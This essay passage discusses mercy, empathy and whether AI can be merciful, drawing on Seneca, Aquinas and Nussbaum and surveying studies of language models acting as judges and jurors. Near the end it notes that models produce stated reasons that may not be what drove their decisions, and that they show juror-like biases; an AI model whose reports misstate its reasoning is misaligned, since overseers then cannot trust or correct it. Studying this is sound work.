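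Seneca, writing about a thousand years before Anselm, also has an answer to Anselm's puzzle. He separates mercy from pardon, which means letting off someone who ought to be punished. The wise man never pardons, because that would neglect his duty. When he shows mercy, he judges "according to equity and goodness" that the milder course is the just one. He can acquit a man who was deceived into a crime, or release enemies who fought for their freedom. Murphy would call these decisions justice, not mercy. Seneca concedes that the difference between pardon and mercy is largely a matter of words, and the same may be true of his disagreement with Murphy.

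### Sorrow and the offender's story

The best-known account on the other side is by the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. In the *Summa Theologiae* he follows Augustine in defining mercy as heartfelt sympathy for another person's distress, which drives us to help if we can. He says we feel this sorrow because we regard the other person's trouble as our own, either because we love them or because we realise that the same thing could happen to us. That is why, in his view, people who think themselves too fortunate to come to harm are often merciless.

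This apparent contradiction of Seneca is partly an accident of translation. Aquinas is writing about *misericordia*, Seneca's word for pity, and he means mercy in the broad sense that includes feeding the hungry. Elsewhere in the book he discusses *clementia*, the mildness of a superior who punishes an inferior, and quotes Seneca with approval. In his view, we relieve suffering out of mercy because it pains us, while a superior reduces a punishment out of clemency because more of it would be unfair. He could therefore accept that a judge might spare a prisoner without feeling sorrow.

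Even for mercy in the broad sense, Aquinas does not require painful feeling. He allows that the sorrow can be a movement of the will, guided by reason, in which we are displeased at someone's suffering without being overcome by it. He also holds that God feels no sorrow but is supremely merciful, because God removes misery. Humans usually show mercy because they feel sorrow, but a being that reliably removed misery for some other reason would not need sorrow.

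The philosopher Martha Nussbaum connects mercy with understanding in *Equity and Mercy* (1993). She begins with Andrea Dworkin's novel *Mercy*, whose narrator has suffered so much violence from men that she kills homeless men she doesn't know. The narrator treats each victim as a stand-in for all men and has no interest in his own life. Nussbaum's merciful judge, by contrast, follows the offender's story as a reader follows a character in a novel, asking what obstacles the person faced and how the choice looked to them. Nussbaum finds the beginnings of this attitude in Aristotle's account of equity and in Seneca.

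For example, a court file may record that a man broke into a pharmacy at night and stole morphine. He may have done it because his mother was dying at home, her prescription had run out on a Friday, and nobody answered the doctor's telephone. A judge who understands this can still find him guilty, but she may see no point in sending him to prison.

This is cognitive empathy, and it supplies the reasons for mercy. It doesn't guarantee mercy, since an offender's story can also show that the crime was colder than it seemed. Mercy is also possible without it, because Edward knew almost nothing about the lives of the six men from Calais. Nussbaum is describing how to be merciful well. But a judge can only use the stories she hears, and some offenders are inarticulate or have nobody to speak for them. Hundreds of thousands of people knew what had happened to Sauvage, which may be part of why Hollande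 pardoned her and not Dimet.

### Empathy without mercy

A person can have plenty of empathy and show no mercy. An extreme example is a torturer who knows exactly what hurts. The young Nero is a milder one. Seneca describes how the prefect Burrus brought Nero an order to execute two robbers, which Nero had put off several times, and Nero cried out that he wished he had never learned to write. Seneca was delighted by this, but he also accepted that an emperor must sometimes sign such orders. If Nero signed, his distress would have made little difference to the robbers.

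Empathy for one person can also make people harsher toward another. A judge who imagines what a burglary was like for an old woman living alone may give the burglar a longer sentence. *Empathy, Target Distress, and Neurohormone Genes Interact to Predict Aggression for Others* (2014), by Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin, reports something similar. Participants read about a student who needed money and was about to compete with a stranger for a cash prize, and they chose how much painfully hot sauce the stranger would have to eat. Those who read that the student was upset about her situation chose more, although the stranger had done nothing wrong.

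Empathy for one person can also lead to unfairness towards others. In *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), Batson and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In one, participants had to assign one of two strangers to a task with pleasant consequences and the other to one with unpleasant consequences. They could use a fair method such as tossing a coin. Some participants read a personal message from one of the strangers and imagined how she felt. They were more likely than the others to skip the fair method and give her the pleasant task. Afterwards, they agreed that this was less fair and less moral than leaving it to chance.

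The other was the experiment with the sick child on a waiting list. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness, and could then move her ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer for a charity's help. Of those who had tried to imagine her feelings, 73% moved her, compared with 33% of those who had listened objectively.

Imagining Sheri's feelings made people willing to set aside a rule for her, as imagining an offender's story is supposed to do. Strictly speaking, this was not mercy, because nobody was about to treat her harshly. But the experiments support both Nussbaum, who thinks that entering into someone's life makes people more lenient, and Seneca, who distrusted pity because people who feel it attend to the suffering in front of them. Here that was Sheri's, since none of the other sick children had been interviewed.

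Whether such partiality is a serious objection to mercy depends on who bears the loss. If Ruth lets Tom keep his tractor, she gives up her own money, but if a parole officer releases a dangerous man because she feels for him, his next victim bears the loss. Seneca makes the same distinction. He compares mercy to generosity, which means giving away one's own property and not someone else's, and says a ruler who overlooks wrongs done to other people isn't showing clemency.

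### The part of empathy that mercy requires

Affective empathy is not necessary for mercy. Edward did not share the fear of the men he spared, and neither Seneca's wise man nor Aquinas's God shares anyone's suffering. Sorrow for a prisoner may lead a judge to mercy, but a judge who feels no sorrow and means to help the prisoner can show him the same mercy.

It is harder to say whether mercy needs empathic concern. If Markosian is right that mercy has to come from compassion for the person spared, it does. If Perry is right that an intention to benefit is enough, a single act can be merciful without empathic concern, and the case of Calais favours Perry. But that kind of mercy is unreliable, since the six men would have died if Philippa had stayed in England. To be merciful reliably, a person needs either real concern for others or a firm principle that has the same effect.

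Mercy requires some understanding of the other person. Perry gives the example of a former mafia member whose old associates will kill him as soon as he leaves prison. A president who pardoned him out of kindness, without knowing this, would harm him. Someone who wants to spare another person must know which treatment would be worse for them, but this is often clear without thinking about their feelings. Edward did not have to imagine what the six men felt to know that execution would be bad for them.

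In less extreme cases, which punishment is lighter may depend entirely on feelings. A headteacher can punish a girl by suspending her for a day or by having her apologise in front of the whole school. Most pupils would find the apology lighter, but this girl has a stammer and dreads speaking in public, so for her it would be far worse. If the headteacher chooses the apology as a kindness, he fails to be merciful because he did not understand how she would feel.

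## Whether a machine can be merciful

A language model with access to the girl's file might have saved the headteacher from his mistake by reminding him of her stammer. A busy school might also let the model choose the punishment. If it chose the day's suspension, she would be better off, but it is less clear that anything would have shown her mercy. Two American law professors think no machine ever could.

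### The argument from role-reversibility

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) claim that mercy is impossible to automate "even in principle". They rely on role-reversibility, the condition that whoever passes judgment could also face such a judgment. A juror who convicts a man of burglary could one day be charged with burglary herself, rightly or wrongly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) had already argued that role-reversibility gives judging a sense of "there but for the grace of god".

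The two professors' 2019 argument was about who has the right to judge. They argued that in a democracy, a judge should be able to tell convicted people that we have all placed these limits on ourselves, and that this time the limits happen to fall on them. They argued that this would be false coming from a machine, and that this mattered even if machines made more accurate decisions than people. Frank Pasquale quotes the argument at length in his review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship.

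The later article connects the idea to mercy. Put as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A judge shows mercy because she recognises that she could have been in the defendant's place.
2. Only someone whom a court could judge and punish in the same way can recognise this about herself.
3. No court could judge and punish a machine in that way.
4. Therefore, a machine cannot show mercy.

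The first premise doesn't fit every case of mercy. The pirate who spares his captive does not expect to walk the plank himself, and the six men of Calais could never have hanged Edward III. A king's fortunes could change, as they did for the king of France, whom Edward's own son captured in 1356, nine years after Calais surrendered. But in Froissart's story Edward spared the men for his wife's sake, not because he imagined his own downfall.

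Seneca is also an awkward source for this argument. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez place role-reversibility in a tradition that includes him, yet he wrote *On Clemency* for Nero, whom no court could have tried. Granirer (2023) stresses in *Absolute Power and Unsustainable Tyranny* that Nero's power was absolute. Seneca did ask Nero to treat his subjects as he would want the gods to treat him, but this reverses the roles only in imagination. If imagining the reversal is enough, the second premise fails, because a judge then needs to be able to imagine being on trial but doesn't need to be at any risk of it.

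Many human judges run little risk of ending up in the defendant's position. A seventy-year-old judge who imposes a forty-year sentence could not expect to live through one, and a rich judge has no need to steal food. These judges are subject to the same laws as everyone else, but their legal status is little evidence of whether they feel that they could have been in the defendant's place.

The third premise is true today, but "even in principle" is a stronger claim. According to the 2019 article, the legal system would be ready for robot judges once it had robot defendants. If a machine had something to lose, as Man and Damasio propose, a court might one day be able to punish it. A human defendant might still feel that a robot's punishment was nothing like prison, but that objection applies only to particular machines.

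According to the article's summary, role-reversibility "facilitates" mercy. This weaker claim is plausible, given what Aquinas observed about people who feel safe from misfortune. But mercy can exist without something that only makes it easier, so the claim does not show that machines can't be merciful.

Delegation causes a further problem. Legislators who vote for automatic speeding fines usually drive, so they remain exposed to the cameras' judgments although they no longer make those judgments themselves. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues along similar lines that role-reversibility serves further ends, which a democracy might achieve in another way once machines do the judging. The best answer is that legislators never meet the people their cameras catch. In the review for Jotwell, Pasquale cites an old principle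 of American administrative law that the same person must hear and decide a case. This is a good reason to want a person present, though again it is mainly about legitimacy.

Brennan-Marquez offered a different reason in a February 2026 lecture. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argued that mercy is undeserved by definition and that legal rules can't fully explain it, so it will be "far harder to automate" than justice. The lack of a full explanation in rules would be a serious obstacle for a program made of hand-written rules. It is less of one for a language model, whose decisions nobody can reduce to rules either, although a decision that no rule explains may also be arbitrary.

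### A system that waives fines

Suppose a city uses cameras and software to fine drivers £70 for using bus lanes. Drivers can write back, and the software cancels some fines for hardship. Leila, who looks after old people in their homes, drove in a bus lane because she was late. She admits she has no excuse, but she has only £85 to last until payday. The software cancels her fine.

This is lenient, and justice didn't require it. Perry's next condition is that Leila was at someone's mercy. Suppose she can appeal if the camera made a mistake, but not if the software turns down a plea of hardship. The city could overrule the software, just as a mayor could overrule a clerk. But if the mayor never looks at the clerk's decisions, people are in practice at the clerk's mercy, and Leila's position is much the same if nobody checks the software.

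The intention to benefit Leila is harder to find, and whether it exists depends on how the software works. If the software follows a rule, such as cancelling the fine of anyone who receives a certain state benefit, it compares two entries in a database and has no aim concerning Leila. The councillors who voted for the rule may have wanted to help poor drivers, in which case the leniency is theirs. If they voted for it because chasing each unpaid fine costs more than £70, they resemble Ruth when she left the tractor because it wasn't worth collecting. Either way, Leila has a right to the waiver and could complain if the city refused it. If there was any mercy, it came when the council voted, perhaps years before she drove in the bus lane.

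The software might instead cancel one fine in twenty at random, regardless of what is in the letters. If it cancelled Leila's, she would be lucky, but nobody would have chosen to spare her. Yet a lottery can be part of a merciful act. If 10,000 poor drivers ask for help and the council can afford to forgive only 500, drawing lots may be the fairest way to choose, and the councillors still mean to help whoever wins.

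The difficult case is a language model trained on 20,000 old letters and the decisions that human officers made about them. It has learned a tendency to cancel fines for people like Leila, though nobody wrote a rule about hardship or foresaw her letter. The model may seem to deserve the credit, since nobody else made this decision.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, gives a reason to doubt that a machine can be merciful. He argues that even if an AI system correctly predicted how a good judge would decide, the prediction would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. On this view, the model cancels Leila's fine because her letter resembles earlier letters that got fines cancelled. The officers who answered those letters may have been merciful, but the model only reproduces their decisions.

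People also learn kindness from examples, so the origin of the tendency can't settle the matter. A more useful test is to change the facts so that the usual kindness does harm. Suppose Leila adds that a cancelled fine stays on file as "disputed" for a month, and that her employer suspends drivers who have a dispute on file. Cancelling the fine would now cost her a month's wages, and letting her pay in instalments would be much better. A model that only connects sad letters with cancelled fines would still cancel it. If a model reliably chose whatever was best for the driver in hundreds of unusual cases like this, it would have something that functions like an intention to benefit them. A single lenient decision is far too little evidence of that, and whether it would be a real intention is a philosophical question.

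Perry's last condition, overcoming an earlier motive to be harsh, has no obvious counterpart in software. The model's estimated probability of "fine" might fall from 0.9 to 0.2 as it processes the letter, but that isn't restraint. Failing this condition shouldn't count for much, because it also excludes the gentlest people. Markosian's requirement of compassion is a more serious obstacle. In his Mercy Court, the model would have to say truthfully that it acted out of compassion for Leila, and nobody has good reason to believe that any current system acts out of compassion.

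| How the software decides | Is the software merciful? | Is the company that built it? | Is the city? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a fixed rule | No | No, it only carried out the city's instructions | Yes, if the councillors meant to help poor drivers |
| At random | No | No | Yes, if it drew lots to share out limited help |
| By a trained tendency | Not if mercy requires compassion; conceivably if an intention to benefit is enough | Perhaps, if it trained the model to be lenient for the drivers' sake | Perhaps, if it chose the model because it was lenient |

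The trained model also makes it easier for everyone to deny responsibility. If it turns down a driver who then can't buy food, the city can blame the company, and the company can blame the old letters.

### Sympathetic defendants and formalist models

A judge who is never affected by a defendant's circumstances is unlikely to show much mercy. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether such circumstances affect OpenAI's GPT-4o, using a simulated appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had previously given the same case to 31 US federal judges. Its four versions varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. A judge who decided strictly by the law would give different answers depending on the precedent but not on the portrayal.

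Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded in the same way. Sympathy had influenced the judges, but precedent had not.

The researchers then tried to make the model behave more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, describes some of the prompts. One asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and another told it to consider sympathy. The model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

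The experiment is limited as evidence about mercy. It had 31 judges for four versions, fewer than eight per version on average. It included no neutral portrayal, so the judges may have been hard on the unsympathetic defendant more than they were gentle with the sympathetic one. The appeal was about whether a conviction should stand, while mercy usually concerns how to treat someone who is guilty.

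In 2026 Posner and Saran published *Silicon Formalism*, a second comparison of judges and AI models, with 61 federal judges and newer models. Participants had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a case in which a driver had injured a friend in an accident while giving him a lift. Some sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule for such questions, and others in South Dakota, which has a looser standard. Lawtee notes in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* that the researchers also varied how sympathetic the parties were. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, but the judges and some other models did not.

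The paper counts any departure from the law as an error, but it concedes that a judge applying a loose standard may be using the discretion the standard allows. This case is also further from mercy than the first, because if a judge bends the law to help an injured passenger, the driver or an insurance company has to pay.

In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that the models are formalist because they learn from the "official story" of law, the reasons judges give in their written opinions. A judge who felt sorry for a defendant will normally cite precedent and leave her feelings out, so a model trained on her opinion learns to cite precedent too.

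Other experiments suggest that instructions matter more than the GPT-4o study found. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions in total, that compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice, whereas people balanced the two. Asking a model to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made it somewhat less rigid, but it remained far more rigid than people. So these models could produce lenient decisions, but had trouble judging when to set a rule aside.

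Models don't always read rules mechanically, either. If a restaurant's sign bans dogs, its text excludes a blind man with a guide dog, but its purpose probably doesn't. Across five experiments on cases where text and purpose can conflict, *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that at least some language models took account of both, much as people do. Aristotle's equity needs this kind of understanding. Mercy requires more, because Leila violated both the text and the purpose of the bus-lane rule.

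### Sentencing and real criminal cases

The newest models look less rigid when they decide whole cases. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote out the court's judgment and two faulty alternatives. The rigid one applied the statute but ignored the circumstances, and the ungrounded one relied on arguments without legal support. The researchers then gave models the evidence, statutes and comparable precedents for 128 of the cases and recorded which of the three judgments each model's outcome was closest to.

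| Model | Court's judgment | Rigid | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% | 20% | 45% |

Tu and colleagues emphasise that when the four commercial models (the first four in the table) miss, they tend to fall back on the statute's default outcome. This happened in about 39 of 53 misses, which fits Posner's picture of the formalist machine. But the misses are a small part of the results, and in most cases these models came closest to what a court had done after weighing the circumstances. The researchers changed the participants' names, but the cases were public, so a model might still have recognised some of them. The test also does not measure leniency, since the circumstances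 of a crime can justify a sentence above the default as well as below it.

Sentencing studies often use the average judge as the standard. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' sentences with the average sentence from a group of judges, and every model was closer to that average than the judges were. The paper concludes that properly prompted models can be more accurate than judges, but acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence.

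Suppose five judges give the same offender 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years. The average is 4 years, and the judges are 1.2 years away from it on average. A model that recommends 4.5 years is only 0.5 away, so by this standard it is more accurate than the average judge. The judge who gave 2 years is one of the two least accurate, but she may have noticed that the offender's daughter would go into care if he were away any longer. If she was merely careless, the model's answer is better. The standard can't distinguish the two cases, so a system trained to do well on it would learn to avoid unusual leniency, whether merciful or careless.

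### Statements that moved the models

Appeals for sympathy can change a language model's verdict, but often to the defendant's disadvantage. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented American criminal cases, producing 432,000 decisions. Each model took on the backgrounds and politics of twelve different jurors and decided each case with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. In one case, a woman who had stabbed her partner told the jury that she had been terrified for her child and was sorry beyond words.

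Wu scored each verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15. Adding the statement left most verdicts unchanged. On average, it made five models more lenient and fifteen harsher. Gemini 3 Flash's scores fell most, by 0.55 points, and those of Alibaba's Qwen3 rose most, by 0.59. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a milder verdict with the statement in 8% of decisions and a harsher one in 14%.

The verdicts don't show that Gemini 3 Flash is merciful or that Qwen3 is cruel, because the statements contained claims of fact as well as feeling. The woman said that her partner had come at her with a bottle, which supports a plea of self-defence, but she also admitted reacting to him, which confirms that she held the knife. Either claim could change a model's verdict. Wu points out that human jurors, too, sometimes take emotional appeals as a sign of guilt. The models were imitating jurors, so their verdicts are predictions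 of how jurors would behave.

The simulated jurors also showed a familiar bias and were generally milder towards defendants whose background resembled their own and harsher towards those from the opposite background. A developer who tried to make a model merciful by having it imitate human jurors might teach it to be merciful mainly to people who resemble the juror it is imitating.

### Fairness or defect

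In the war-crimes appeal, it seems good that sympathy for the defendant didn't affect GPT-4o's decision, because his likeability had no bearing on the legal question. A court that lets charming people off will be harder on awkward ones. Suppose two men commit the same burglary, and one weeps and speaks eloquently about his regret while the other stares at the floor because he is frightened. A judge who is more lenient with the first man because of his tears treats the second unfairly.

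Posner draws a different lesson from his results. Law students apply rules as rigidly as the models do, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. Experienced judges who depart from the rules may have learned when following them leads to injustice, but experience can also teach bad habits. For example, a judge may have learned that nobody will object if she is kinder to defendants who remind her of her son.

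Much of this disagreement disappears if one separates a sympathetic manner from sympathetic circumstances. Tears and good looks are poor reasons for leniency, but if the second burglar looks after a disabled brother, a fair judge would consider that, because prison would harm someone who did nothing wrong. Researchers could test whether a model makes this distinction by writing versions of one case that vary the defendant's eloquence and his family circumstances separately. A good judge's sentence would depend on the circumstances but not on the eloquence. The experiments so far have mostly varied the two together, so a model that ignores both may be ignoring good reasons for leniency along with bad ones.

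Even if a model passed, that would show only that it responds to the right reasons. This would be valuable in software that advises a court, but the judge who acts on the advice would still be the one with the power to punish or spare the prisoner.

### Whether to automate mercy

People have good reasons to distrust human mercy. Liu's *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) recounts a well-known study of Israeli parole hearings, in which the chance of a favourable ruling was about 65% just after a food break and fell to nearly zero before the next one. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites the same study alongside *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, in which the economists Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan found that Louisiana judges gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. The parole result is disputed.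 Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in 2011 that prisoners without lawyers, who have worse chances anyway, tended to come last before a break. But the general worry doesn't depend on the parole study, because Liu also lists research in which attractive defendants got milder outcomes and judges favoured their own ethnic group.

Some philosophers would welcome less need for mercy. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that automated systems can make people freer and more equal by removing officials' discretion. On their view, people are unfree when others dominate them, and automation can help prevent this. Perry's account connects this argument to mercy, since it holds that only people who are at someone's mercy can receive it. If a fixed rule cancels Leila's fine, she doesn't have to describe her bank balance to a stranger and hope he is in a good mood. A rule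 can also help drivers who are too ashamed to write or don't know that they can.

Someone still uses discretion when deciding which benefits qualify for a waiver, and a driver who is just as poor but has never claimed any doesn't get the waiver. A human officer with some freedom could make an exception for him. With a trained model, even the people who run it may not know whom it leaves out.

A model's bias can also affect more people than an officer's. If one of a city's fifty officers dislikes young men, he treats a fiftieth of them unfairly, whereas a single model with the same bias treats all of them unfairly. Some models may sympathise too readily with one side. Liu asked five of them to rate the character of a student named Lucia, whose classmate had borrowed her iPad. When the classmate broke it, the models rated Lucia between 0.5 and 1.9 points higher, although the damage had no bearing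 on her character. People in a comparable experiment rated the victim half a point higher on a nine-point scale. Liu ran each prompt only ten times and measured opinions of character rather than sentencing decisions. But a court that relied on such a model might find that it sympathised more readily with victims than with the guilty, who most need mercy.

Accountability is another reason to keep people involved. Even in a close case, Posner said in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Voters and reporters can ask a named official why she refused a pardon. A model will produce reasons on request, but Posner noted that they may not be what led to the decision.

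Much depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and to whom. If the software cancels the fine of a driver who could easily have afforded it, the city loses £70, but if it releases a violent prisoner because his letter resembled those of harmless ones, somebody else may get hurt. A city could therefore reasonably let software waive small fines, such as those for driving in bus lanes, as long as a person reads every letter before refusing a waiver. Leila would get her answer within seconds, and a driver whose hardship fits no pattern in the old letters would still reach someone with the power to make an exception. In parole, a person would have to make the decision whether the answer was yes or no, because letting software release prisoners on its own could put other people in danger.
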